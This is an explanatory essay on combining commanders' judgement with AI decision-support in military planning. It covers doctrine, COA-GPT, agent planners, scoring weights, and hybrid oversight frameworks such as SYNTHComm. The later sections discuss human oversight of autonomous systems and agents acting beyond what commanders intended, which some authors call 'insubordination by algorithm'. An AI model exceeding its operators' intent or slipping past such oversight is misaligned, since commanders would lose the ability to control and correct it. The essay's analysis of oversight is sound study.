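# Combining Human Judgement and Machine Recommendation in Military Command

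## Command, staff work and the two ways of adding a machine

A military commander usually decides with the help of a staff of officers, who gather reports, work out what the force can do, draft several plans and recommend one. The commander then chooses. Armed forces are now giving part of the staff's work to decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends a decision but leaves a person to make it. Some of these systems sort drone footage and mark likely targets, while others compare plans or forecast supply problems. In July 2026 American officers declared their newest command system, Next Generation Command and Control, ready for rollout across the whole army. According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), every level from the single soldier to the corps can run AI tools on the system.

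Proposals for combining machine recommendations with a commander's judgement fall roughly into two families. Hybrid frameworks divide tasks and authority between people and machines. Dialectical frameworks set human and machine positions against each other before anyone decides. To see what either would change, it helps to know what a commander and a staff each do, and where in their work a machine's recommendation arrives.

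### Command and control

Command and control are different things, though soldiers usually name them together. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines command as the lawful authority that a person, never a headquarters, holds over subordinates by rank or assignment. A commander can delegate authority but remains responsible for how subordinates use it. Control is the regulation of forces so that they carry out the commander's intent. It deals mostly with things a staff can measure, such as a column's speed, its ammunition use and the range of a gun.

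Software fits most easily on the control side. But the Army counts choosing a plan as part of command, and a ranked list of plans is a product of control that reaches the commander just when that choice is due. It is unclear whether a commander who accepts the top-ranked plan has decided anything. If the plan then goes badly, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly bear responsibility.

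Western armies also try, at least on paper, to keep control loose. Mission command is the doctrine of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them choose how. It goes back to Prussian reformers who concluded, after Napoleon beat their army at Jena, that the officer on the spot often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The commander's intent, a short statement of purpose and desired end state, guides subordinates toward a common goal when the plan no longer fits. The U.S. Army wants it brief enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. Its manual gives the example of the invasion of Sicily in 1943, when high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked the enemy positions they found nearby, and some German reports put their strength at ten times the real figure.

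NATO defines mission command as clear, centralised intent with decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on AI and military leadership, objects that every army decentralises execution, including Russia's, so the term means something only if subordinates also make decisions. The article would therefore centralise the intent and as little else as possible. On that reading, software that tells a company commander how to take a hill takes away a decision that mission command leaves to the commander.

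Even so, the right amount of freedom varies with the task. The U.S. Army lists river crossings among the operations that may need tighter, more central control, because many units must closely coordinate their movements in a short time. A pursuit needs much less central control. River crossings are therefore fairly well suited to machine planning, and results from them might not apply to a pursuit.

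### Planning a river crossing in seven steps

Suppose a brigade of about 4,000 soldiers must cross a river so that a second brigade can pass through the first and seize a road junction beyond. An American staff would plan this with the military decision-making process, a seven-step method for turning a mission into an order. The governing manual is the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022). *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) introduces a newer handbook written to correct weaknesses that trainers repeatedly saw in exercises, and reports that staffs do better when they have practised the method beforehand. An older handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, covers the practical details of each step.

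The process begins with receipt of mission. The executive officer, who runs the staff, works out the available time and draws up a timetable. The staff sends a first warning order to the subordinate units so that the engineers can start moving their bridging equipment before a plan exists.

Mission analysis comes next. The staff reads the higher headquarters' order, studies the ground and the enemy, and separates facts from assumptions. One assumption is that the river will not rise overnight, which someone should be checking. The commander issues an initial intent, which is to hold enough of the far bank for the second brigade to pass through before the enemy's reserve reaches the river. The staff also sets the criteria for judging plans later. Doing this early removes one source of bias, since nobody has a favourite plan yet.

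In the third step the staff develops courses of action, which are candidate plans for achieving the mission. The brigade has three. It can cross at a northern site, where a road runs down to the bank and engineers can build a bridge quickly, but where the enemy expects it. It can cross at a southern bend with soft banks and few defenders. Or it can stage a feint in the north and cross in the south. Each plan has to be feasible, acceptable in expected losses and risk, suitable to the commander's intent, distinguishable from the others, and complete. A plan that needs more bridging than the engineers own is not feasible, and two plans that use the same site with the battalions in a different order are not distinguishable.

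The staff then plays out each plan on a map, in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. This step is called course of action analysis, or war-gaming. In *Military Decisionmaking Process*, the intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win, which forces the others to find an answer to each enemy move. The executive officer acts as neutral controller. Officers should not defend a plan because they wrote it, or let their sense of what the commander wants affect the result. When time is short, the staff can confine the game to one critical area, such as a river crossing site.

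The staff then compares the courses of action, often with a decision matrix. It scores each one on each criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds up the results. In this invented example, a score of 3 is best and 1 is worst.

| Course of action | Speed | Low losses | Simplicity | Total if speed counts triple | Total if low losses count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern site | 3 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 9 |
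| Southern bend | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Northern feint, southern crossing | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 11 |

Both totals use the same scores, but the order reverses. In the Army's process, the executive officer normally proposes the weights and the commander adjusts them, so much of the decision can be made before anyone calculates the totals.

In the sixth step, approval, the commander picks a plan, changes one, or rejects them all and sends the staff back to the third step. A changed plan goes through the war game again. The commander also states how much risk is acceptable. In the last step, orders production, the staff writes an order that sets out each battalion's task and the reason for it.

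Much of this staff work is clerical. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, describe planners who reconcile spreadsheets by hand while the briefings they are preparing go out of date. Software is appealing here because it can sort the incoming reports, draft courses of action, run the war game many times or fill in the matrix. Each of these jobs comes before the commander's approval and affects what the commander is asked to approve.

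### Boyd's loop and the quarrel over "orient"

The seven steps can take days. Once the first boats are in the water, decisions come much faster and are usually described by the observe–orient–decide–act (OODA) loop, which the US Air Force pilot and strategist John Boyd first drew up to explain air combat. If scouts report forty trucks moving away from the far bank, that is the observation. Orienting means interpreting the report, since the enemy may be withdrawing or may be clearing the road for a counterattack. The commander then decides whether to hurry the bridge or hold the leading battalion back, and the brigade acts, which changes what the scouts see next.

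The OODA loop is popularly taken to mean that the side that completes it faster wins. The US Department of Defense drew on this idea in its strategy for connecting sensors and headquarters across the services, which aims to let commanders complete the cycle faster than an adversary. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that this reading leaves out most of what Boyd meant. In Boyd's fuller version, orientation draws on culture, past experience and unfolding events, and it governs the other three steps, even what an observer notices.

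This is why "orient" is the disputed step. A machine can orient faster than any staff if that means merging sensor reports into one map, but the case is much less clear if it means understanding what the trucks are for. A system trained on earlier battles might label them a withdrawal because most columns heading away from a river were withdrawing, and an enemy who knew this could send trucks that way to fake one. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that software can help a commander orient by picking out correlations and likely developments, but that it works from historical data and fixed parameters and may narrow the options anyone considers.

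Some scholars would not build on Boyd's loop. Johnson reports their complaints that it is too simple, overrates speed, has little to offer outside air combat and cannot be falsified. Its defenders reply that Boyd offered it as an analogy for how commanders adapt, never as a tested model. That defence seems fair, but an analogy cannot show that faster decisions win battles.

Johnson's own argument starts from the fact that an enemy reacts. Machine predictions get worse where past cases are few, where someone has tampered with the data, or where the other side changes the rules, all of which are common in war. Johnson doubts that the obvious remedy, a division of labour in which the machine predicts and the person judges, can be maintained. Officers under stress lean on the machine, rival states push each other to go faster, and whatever selects the data has already influenced the judgement.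 Restricting the software to low levels of command does not contain the problem either, because a small tactical decision can have strategic results. People at every level therefore have to judge whether a prediction is reliable, notice when the aim has changed, and adjust or overrule the system. For this reason, Johnson concludes that automating the decision loop makes human judgement more important.

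It may also leave people less able to exercise it. Johnson describes the "strategic corporal", a term from the US Marine general Charles Krulak for a junior leader whose choices have large consequences. At the river, this is the lieutenant on the far bank, who must now lead the platoon in combat and assess an algorithm at the same time. Johnson also describes the "tactical general", who has a live picture of that platoon and starts directing it from a distant headquarters. If the radio link then fails, the lieutenant must decide alone, with little practice in doing so.

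Johnson offers this argument as theory to guide later research, and no experiment supports it. It also concerns the narrow, single-task systems of 2022, so its claims about what software cannot do weaken as software improves. Its claims about organisations remain more relevant. A more capable system gives the general a better picture of the situation and the lieutenant more reason to defer, so the pressure on mission command probably grows as systems improve.

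Matei and Reed draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same doctrine. In their design, software condenses the mass of data going up the chain of command and sends down only what each unit needs, which would leave junior commanders freer to act. They accept that senior officers with a clear view of the battlefield will be tempted to micromanage, and they propose careful integration in response. The disagreement is about habits of command as much as software, and those habits differ between armies.

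### Where the person stands

In public argument about military AI, people often confuse autonomous weapons with decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without a further human decision. A decision-support system only produces a map, a ranking, a draft order or a list of proposed targets, and a person is supposed to decide whether and how to act on it.

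A second set of terms describes how much control that person has over the machine's actions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. For example, the software proposes firing on an artillery battery across the river, and nothing fires until an officer agrees. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when an air-defence gun beside the bridge engages incoming drones unless its operator intervenes. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. A munition that circles over the far bank until it detects a radar, then dives on it, can work this way. Johnson lists Israel's Harpy, a weapon of this type, among the AI-enabled weapons that armed forces have already fielded or developed.

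Decision support puts a human in the loop by definition, but this guarantees less human control than the label suggests. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out that support shades into automation when junior leaders under time pressure follow recommendations without examining them. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice, or to miss what it leaves out, without adequate checking. The phrase "in the loop" also suits a single act, such as firing a missile, better than it suits planning, which is a chain of choices. The brigade commander is in the loop when signing the crossing order, but software may already have drafted and scored all three courses of action.

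### Hybrid and dialectical frameworks

A hybrid framework is a proposal for dividing tasks and authority between people and machines. For the river crossing, the brigade might let software estimate how long each site would take to bridge, draw up the traffic schedule, and move vehicles between lanes during the crossing without approval. The commander would still choose the site and approve fire on the far bank. The commander would also set limits beforehand, for instance that no ambulance ever loses its place in the queue. Setting such limits is a form of upstream authority, which people exercise before the moment of action through design, settings and limits.

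Somebody has to choose where the line between human and machine runs, as Peter Layton points out in *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Designers can give more weight to the machine or to the people, depending on the purpose and context of the decision. If they don't choose, Layton warns, the machine's bias towards what can be counted may come to dominate the thinking of the people working with it.

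A dialectical framework is a proposal to have the staff and the software challenge each other's recommendations. If the staff recommends the northern site for a bridge, the software must produce the strongest case against it, perhaps that enemy guns could hit the bridge within ten minutes of it appearing. The staff must answer that case and also challenge the software's choice of the southern bend, where last week's rain has softened banks that the stored map still shows as firm. The commander hears both sides before choosing. Staffs already do something similar without a machine when the intelligence officer plays the enemy in a war game and tries to win.

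Under the hybrid arrangement, if the software and an officer disagree about a traffic lane, a rule made beforehand determines whose view prevails. In the dialectical version, the disagreement itself is useful, and the purpose of the procedure is to reveal it while there is still time to change the plan.

"Dialectical" is a descriptive label for a family of proposals, not an established doctrine, and a brigade staff might well not recognise the word. Many real proposals mix the two approaches. A brigade could easily let software run the traffic on the bridge, which is a hybrid use, and also require it to produce arguments against the choice of site, which is a dialectical one.

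## How a machine recommendation is made and what it settles in advance

Hybrid and dialectical frameworks both start from an existing recommendation. Before it reaches the commander's screen, people and software have chosen which data to use, estimated where the unseen enemy is, selected which plans to compare and set the criteria for ranking them. A commander who can reject the top plan but can't see those earlier choices has less control than they appear to have.

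A recommendation usually passes through six steps: collection, fusion, generation of options, simulation, ranking and display. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe a design in which software carries out all six. Park works for South Korea's defence ministry and Kim for its defence research agency. The design is a blueprint without test results, but it shows at which step each choice is made.

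### From a sensor report to a ranked list

Collection turns reports from drones, radars and soldiers, and standing records such as fuel stocks, into data that software can read. Breaking Defense (2025) describes American planning data, including the load limits of road bridges, as scattered across incompatible systems, so staff officers spend hundreds of hours gathering it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, examined ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air sorties and found that access to data was a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Much of the data a tool would need sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. If the engineers at the river keep their bridging stocks in an unconnected spreadsheet, the software will plan with an old figure or none. Whoever chose which sources to connect therefore made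 a tactical decision, probably without realising it.

Fusion merges those records into one picture of the ground, the weather and both forces. NATO's version of the Maven Smart System, a platform that American forces have also used in combat, did this in the exercise Steadfast Duel, according to JAPCC (2026), the journal of NATO's air power centre. In the South Korean design, fusion also fills gaps. The software starts with a template of how the enemy's doctrine arranges a force, with command posts on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery behind hills. It fits the template to the terrain and then to the units that sensors have found, and a generative model estimates where the remaining units are. If the enemy ignores doctrine, these estimates will be wrong. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. Unless the designers carry that uncertainty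 into the later steps, an estimated battery in a simulated battle will fire just like an observed one.

To generate options, the software needs this picture, a list of friendly forces and a mission. A language model reads the higher headquarters' order and extracts the tasks and their purpose. Park and colleagues want more precision here than anywhere else, since a misread mission spoils every plan that follows. They also believe that current AI can generate all possible courses of action once it has the routes, the enemy positions and the friendly assets. That can only be true of plans built from actions the designers have defined. If nobody has defined a feint, the software cannot propose feinting at the northern site and crossing in the south.

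Simulation then runs each plan against an enemy and estimates success, losses and time. The software is designed to rank the enemy's likely plans and test every friendly plan against the most likely one. A plan that does well in that test may still fail against a less likely but more dangerous response.

The choice of simulated enemy can greatly change how successful a plan appears. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Zhengzhou University, simulated bombers and fighters attacking a defended target. In the easier of two scenarios, plans from the language model Qwen3-Max-Thinking succeeded 67% of the time when another language model directed the defence, but only 4% of the time against an opponent that the team had trained to predict where the aircraft would fly. They succeeded 7% of the time against a basic opponent called No_Brain, so a more sophisticated enemy did not always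 mean a lower success rate. A commander shown only the 67% figure would judge the same plans very differently from one shown only the 4% figure.

Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, found a smaller effect in 50 invented scenarios. The friendly side's win rate fell from 92% to 82% when the opposing side could pick the best of eight responses instead of producing just one. They also found that a setting meant to change how the scenario framed the situation had no effect, because the program stored the value and never used it. Anyone who tested the plans by varying that setting would have wrongly concluded that framing made no difference.

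Ranking combines the estimates into a single order, using weights that somebody has to choose. Huang and colleagues calculate a plan quality score in this way:

quality = λ₁ × success rate − λ₂ × cost − λ₃ × deviation from the planned route

Cost here means lost aircraft and spent ammunition, and each λ is a weight.

The last step is display, where designers still make choices such as how many plans to show and whether to give a single figure or a range. Park and colleagues want the screen to show how each predicted outcome arose and at which phase a plan gains or loses its advantage. That would help a commander find a bad assumption, but it would not justify the plan. Annett and Giordano (2025) point out in *The Agentic Database and Military Command* that a list of the data that most influenced a recommendation does not explain why anyone should act on it.

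### COA-GPT, an early worked example

COA-GPT, a planning assistant from the US Army's research laboratory, was an early attempt to give much of this work to a general-purpose language model. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) ran it on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Those models are long out of date and the scores are only of historical interest, but the paper includes the full prompts, which makes it unusually easy to see what the models were given.

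A standing prompt instructed the model to act as a commander's assistant and to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others. The prompt also included short excerpts from doctrine on forms of manoeuvre, attack and defence. The user then added the mission, a description of the terrain, and the type and exact coordinates of every unit on both sides. In some runs the user also supplied an image of the forces laid over a satellite photograph.

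Within seconds the model returned a named plan, a short description and one order for each friendly unit, which the software drew as arrows on a map. There were only two kinds of order: move to a point and fight anything met on the way, or attack one particular enemy unit. The commander could use ordinary language to request revised plans as many times as necessary. The software simulated and scored a plan only after the commander approved it.

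The test was a river crossing in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The enemy ground units moved to fixed defensive positions and fired on whatever came within range, and the one enemy aviation unit flew a fixed patrol. A side gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost or sent back over a bridge. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times.

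They also standardised the commander's feedback, so every plan received the same two comments. The first was that both friendly aviation units should attack the enemy's aviation. The second was that the scout should go alone to one bridge, and the other ground units should split into two groups to go after the enemy's two artillery units.

Even without feedback, the plans the model wrote from text alone outscored the earlier AI methods on average. The best of those methods had needed to train on 112,000 simulated battles. Feedback raised the model's scores and made them more consistent, and the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score.

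COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did, with or without feedback. The human expert lost the fewest, and also destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start and never changed it, whereas the human and the other AI methods adjusted their orders throughout the battle. That is plausible, but the test does not show whether the plans were bad or were reasonable and did poorly because nobody was allowed to adjust them.

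The scoring made these losses look minor. Suppose one plan gets 12 units across, destroys 15 enemy units and loses 4 of its own. It scores 120 + 150 − 40 = 230. A second plan that gets 12 across, destroys 11 and loses none also scores 230. By giving both kinds of loss the same value, the researchers set an exchange rate of one friendly unit for one enemy unit. A commander who knew about that rate might reject it immediately.

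Part of the improvement after feedback belongs to the people who wrote the two comments, because both contained real tactical ideas and the second comes close to dictating the plan. On speed, the paper compares seconds of planning with the training time of other AI methods, but gives no time for a human staff on the same problem. The US Air Force's later DASH experiments did attempt a comparison with human staff.

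COA-GPT is still in use as a research platform. In July 2026 the laboratory tried it at Fort Irwin, California, during the Army's largest experimental exercise. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders at several levels can now direct AI agents by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap in new components without rebuilding the system. The article gives no figures for casualties or plan quality, so it is unclear whether the old weakness persists.

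### Gallitelli's objection to counting

Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army thinks COA-GPT's scoring repeats a mistake from the Vietnam War. His *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* compares its count of destroyed enemy units to the "body count" used there. Under US defence secretary Robert McNamara, the number of enemy dead became a measure of progress in a war where captured ground meant little. Units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and even accurate figures would have been a poor guide to the enemy's will to keep fighting. Gallitelli cites a history by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

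A plan that destroys the most enemy units can also look best, even when bypassing the enemy would achieve the mission with less fighting. The score leaves out harm to civilians, the population's attitude and anything that happens after the battle.

Gallitelli also criticizes the simulation in which COA-GPT's plans run. The planner has the exact position of every unit, and nothing breaks down or gets lost. Gallitelli calls this a "closed ontology" and contrasts it with friction, the term the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used for the countless small things that go wrong in war. Plans that work perfectly in the simulation might fail in a real war, and commanders might take the precise scores as an objective answer.

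The body-count comparison seems a fair measure of the danger of a bad score, but Gallitelli's further charge of overfitting applies less well. An overfitted system has learned its training examples too closely to cope with new cases. The language model had not trained on this battle, and the score played no part in writing the plans. The charge better suits the older AI methods, which practised on one map thousands of times. It would apply to COA-GPT if a staff generated dozens of plans and kept the highest-scoring one, because that would favour plans that exploit quirks of the simulator. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge that their simulated enemy was simplistic and list a more realistic one as future work.

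Gallitelli considers force ratios indispensable for judging whether a force is large enough for its task, and also acknowledges that COA-GPT has advantages. The software can produce dozens of courses of action, while a human staff usually has time for only two or three. It also reduces the number of people a headquarters needs, which makes the headquarters harder to find and destroy.

Gallitelli proposes a successor that would attach a confidence estimate and a range of risk to every plan, and would keep revising orders during the battle. One suggested method is the partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true situation is hidden. The software would assign probabilities to several possible enemy positions and look for a plan that does well across them. This would greatly reduce false precision, but it would not fix the score's omissions,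 because a careful range for friendly casualties still doesn't account for civilians.

### What the weights decide

Suppose the brigade's software compares two routes to the far bank. Option A goes straight through a riverside town, and option B goes around it. The software fills in the same kind of decision matrix that a staff uses, scoring each option out of 10.

| Option | Speed | Own-force protection | Civilian protection | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
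|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, through the town | 9 | 6 | 4 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| B, around the town | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.7 | 7.1 |

The first set of weights favours A and the second favours B, so whoever sets the weights has made part of the decision.

A smaller change in the weights than the table suggests would flip the order. If own-force protection stays at 0.3 and the rest of the weight shifts between speed and civilian protection, the order flips when speed drops below about 0.44. It would be hard to justify giving speed 0.5 rather than 0.43, yet that difference decides whether the brigade drives through the town.

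Leaving out a criterion is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If civilian protection is left out and the other two weights are scaled up to add to one, A wins by 7.9 to 6.4. Neither COA-GPT's score nor the plan quality score from Zhengzhou has a term for civilians. Vidra and colleagues use default weights of 0.5 for effectiveness, 0.3 for cost and 0.2 for risk. These are harmless in a benchmark, the only use they were meant for, but defaults tend to go unchanged. A planning tool can apply them without the executive officer and the commander ever discussing them.

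A commander who compares plans by instinct also weighs speed against civilian lives, but nobody can inspect those weights. This is a good argument for written weights, which people can at least dispute. To make that possible, the screen has to show the weights, preferably along with the point at which the recommendation would change.

Adding up weighted scores also assumes that enough speed can make up for any amount of civilian harm. A commander who rejects that assumption needs a minimum score for civilian protection instead of a weight. If the software discarded every plan scoring under 5 on civilian protection, it would rule out plan A whatever the weights were. Such limits are one way to encode a commander's intent in advance.

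### Agents that do their own searching

In the early experiments, people chose what information the model received. COA-GPT worked from a list of units supplied by the user. In 2023 a volunteer team from the company Scale AI built Hermes, a planning model for an exercise at the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. The team loaded it with doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence (Jensen and Tadross, 2023, *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*). The students then asked it questions, such as how a particular country uses its diesel submarines. Its answers about doctrine were good, though language models of the time had difficulty with distances and counting. Jensen and Tadross left the students to check the answers and watch for invented facts.

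Planning systems in 2025 and 2026 increasingly use agents, which are language models that can use tools and take many steps toward a goal without a new instruction for each one. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) gives a hypothetical account of what agents would add to Lattice, Anduril's battlefield system. As far as its authors know, Lattice still merges data through pipelines with a fixed structure. An agent could read a patrol's report of vehicles near a tree line at dusk, connect it to unusual heat readings from the night before and flag a possible threat, without an analyst tagging either record. If its task were to keep control of the air over one sector, it could set its own sub-goals and reorder them when a new radar track appeared, whereas older planning software needs people to list the possible goals beforehand.

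In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project to bring AI agents into American headquarters in the Pacific and Europe. It is intended to produce draft plans and orders, automated war games, and comparisons of each plan's advantages and risks (DefenseScoop, 2025). beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, quoting IEEE Spectrum, adds that several agents critique a plan from the perspectives of different military domains and flag weaknesses that the human planners missed. The Pacific command tried some of this in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. The finished system is supposed to query internal databases and run the Defense Department's own simulations. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center predicts that agents will save hundreds of staff hours in each planning cycle by drafting orders to subordinate units after a commander chooses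 a plan.

When an agent does the searching, the choices made in advance are harder to find. With Hermes, an officer could read the list of loaded documents and see what was missing. An agent may miss evidence because of which databases it is allowed to open, which searches it happens to try and when it stops, so two runs on the same question may draw on different evidence. To check the result, an officer needs a record of the searches, including those that found nothing.

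Annett and Giordano, both of the US National Defense University, describe the same change as a shift from databases that store records to databases that reason and act on them. They see value in software that can follow links between scattered intelligence reports. They also worry about behaviour that nobody programmed or expected and that could go beyond what the commander intended, which they call "insubordination by algorithm".

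Many newer planners also divide the work among several agents. In the Zhengzhou system, one agent finds routes, another estimates success, losses and time for each, and a third turns the best routes into timed orders for every aircraft. A rule-based checker then rejects any plan that breaks the limits on resources or timing and sends it back for repair. Against a trained opponent, these plans succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 49% for the best single model tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same team built the planner and the opponent, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

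Vidra and colleagues tested a council of five planning agents, in which opposing agents attacked each proposal and an adjudicator had the best two revised. The adjudicator chose a revised plan in 76% of scenarios. Compared with a single unrevised plan facing a strong opponent, the friendly side's average advantage score rose slightly, from 0.485 to 0.509, but the win rate stayed at 82%. These agents were simple sampling programs, so language models might do better. Still, the result is a warning that a plan can go through a lot of criticism and revision without winning more often.

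### Why something has to filter

A commander can't avoid most of these hidden choices by looking at everything. The law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s, explains why. It comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and holds that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it must counter. Variety here means the number of distinct states that something can be in.

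Suppose the enemy at the river can make 12 moves and the commander has 4 responses, each of which leads to a different result against each move. However well the commander chooses, at least 12 ÷ 4 = 3 different outcomes remain possible. To guarantee the one outcome they want, the commander would need 12 responses.

A 2026 paper in NATO's lessons-learned library applies this law to command. A modern battlefield produces far more variety than one person can handle, so a machine must filter what the commander sees, and that filtering can shape the decision.

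Filtering groups situations together so that a person can handle them, but it doesn't reduce what the enemy can do. The grouping is harmless as long as everything in a group calls for the same response, and somebody has to judge that in advance. If the software classifies forty trucks as a withdrawal, the commander never gets to ask what they are for. The commander may be free to choose any of the plans on the screen, but all of them may assume that the enemy is leaving.

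Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) summarises another article by Annett and Giordano, who call such systems "epistemic actors" because they determine which data count and present the options. The phrase overstates the role of a conventional pipeline, since people chose the sources and set the thresholds. It better describes an agent that decides for itself where to look.

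Human staffs have always filtered information too, and Matei and Reed treat the resulting difference in what each level knows as a pillar of mission command. This is reasonable, because a general who received every platoon's reports could not command effectively. But a commander can ask an intelligence officer what was left out of the briefing and why, and can also ask a second officer, who might have left out different things. Software would need to offer something similar, such as a way to see the discarded reports and regroup them. If every headquarters uses the same filter, commanders may not be able to get a second opinion.

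A commander can also satisfy Ashby's law by increasing the number of responses, which means letting subordinates decide for themselves. Ten junior leaders can respond to ten situations at once without sending them all up through the filter. The lieutenant on the far bank can look at the trucks directly and may notice that they are empty.

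## Hybrid frameworks: dividing authority between people and machines

Before a brigade lets software control part of a river crossing, someone has to decide who sets the goal, who can overrule the software and what it should do if the radio link fails. A hybrid framework sets out these rules. American, Australian and Chinese authors have proposed some in recent years. Most have not been implemented, so a useful test is to work through each design to the point where something goes wrong.

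All of these frameworks rely to some extent on upstream authority, or control in advance. For example, a commander who sets traffic priorities at noon controls what happens on the bridge at midnight. At noon the commander has time to think but poor information about midnight. The officer on the bank at midnight has better information but very little time. Much of the disagreement between the frameworks is about how to handle this trade-off.

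### Checkpoints or encoded intent

Annett and Giordano, the National Defense University researchers who warned of "insubordination by algorithm", call their proposal Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. Their three accounts of it, published between September 2025 and May 2026, differ on when a person should act.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, grant autonomy to particular functions instead of whole systems. Software that classifies sensor reports could have wide latitude, while designating or attacking a target would need immediate human evaluation and approval. They accept that this slows decisions, but they think the delay is worth it because only people can judge whether the harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the military gain.

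The 2025 design has three parts. Performance standards cover how accurate and timely the software's inferences are, how well it copes with change and recovers from faults, and whether its outputs stay within legal and ethical limits. Correction mechanisms predict errors, reconfigure the system and can stop a mission. Oversight is split among engineers, who write the underlying logic, commanders, who set the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries, and field supervisors, who stay in contact with the running system and can override or halt it. An archive records the system's outputs, its sequence of decisions and what the operators did, so that investigators can trace an action back to people.

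The correction mechanisms look like the weak point. Annett and Giordano want every anomaly to produce a signal that a person can recognise in time to respond. Software can flag a dead sensor, but not an error that looks normal. If the system confidently labels forty trucks a withdrawal when they are clearing the road for a counterattack, it detects no anomaly, and the field supervisor has no reason to step in.

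Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, published in April, add a scale of autonomy with five levels.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decide directly | Overconfidence in the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts, shapes courses of action | Keep primary authority but lean on the system | Fewer options, and bias that enters early |
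| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Watch and intervene | Passive monitoring |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within a set mission | Design and authorise in advance | Responsibility spread over too many people |
| 5. High autonomy | Directs itself across complex environments | Oversee strategy, away from the moment of action | Escalation, and actions nobody can attribute |

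Planning tools such as COA-GPT belong at level 2, where the system begins to frame the problem before anyone deliberates. Each level calls for different human work. At level 2 the staff should question the assumptions behind the options, and at level 3 the organisation should enforce regular reviews instead of trusting people to watch a screen. By level 5 most of the control comes from testing before deployment and limits set by doctrine. Annett and Giordano argue that danger comes less from autonomy than from people's weakening engagement with it.

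Authority can move up or down the scale during an operation. High-risk situations call for deeper human involvement, while time-sensitive ones can use more autonomy, with safeguards. A river crossing under fire is both high-risk and time-sensitive, so the rule calls for deeper human involvement while also allowing more autonomy. The scale gives no way to choose between them.

The April account also requires human-in-the-loop checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds. A month later, *Synthesized Command & Control*, by the same two authors in Breaking Defense, called the idea that no machine may use lethal force without human approval "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that by the time a person is asked to approve a strike, software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, so the person can choose only from the options that remain. Requiring approval for every earlier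 step would give up the speed that made the software attractive. They would instead translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that govern each automated decision as it happens.

They describe this with a model from signal processing. A(ƒ) is the software's behaviour, sorted by how quickly each part of it changes. Low frequencies hold what rarely changes, such as the commander's intent and policy limits. High frequencies hold fast reactions to local conditions. A weighting function W(ƒ) strengthens or weakens each part, much as an equaliser turns the bass up and the treble down, and S(ƒ) is what the system actually does. If W works like an ordinary filter, then:

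S(ƒ) = W(ƒ) × A(ƒ)

For example, setting W to 1 at low frequencies and 0.3 at high frequencies would give a traffic system that sticks to the commander's priorities and rarely reorders the queue.

Frequency measures how fast something changes, which is different from how much it matters. The rule against shooting wounded soldiers never changes, but whether the person on the far bank is wounded can change in a second. Turning down the high frequencies could make the software slower to react to that change. The article also uses S(ƒ) inconsistently, to mean realised behaviour in the text and supervisory constraints in the figure. For now, the model is best read as a preliminary idea.

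The April and May accounts are probably compatible for traffic or supply, because the April text already counts "upstream design authority" as a form of human involvement. They are harder to reconcile for a strike, because in 2025 a person had to approve the attack, and by May 2026 encoded intent appears able to replace that approval. Annett and Giordano don't explain the change or say whether the April checkpoints still apply. Their argument shows that a final approval is not enough, which is a better reason to add earlier controls than to remove the approval.

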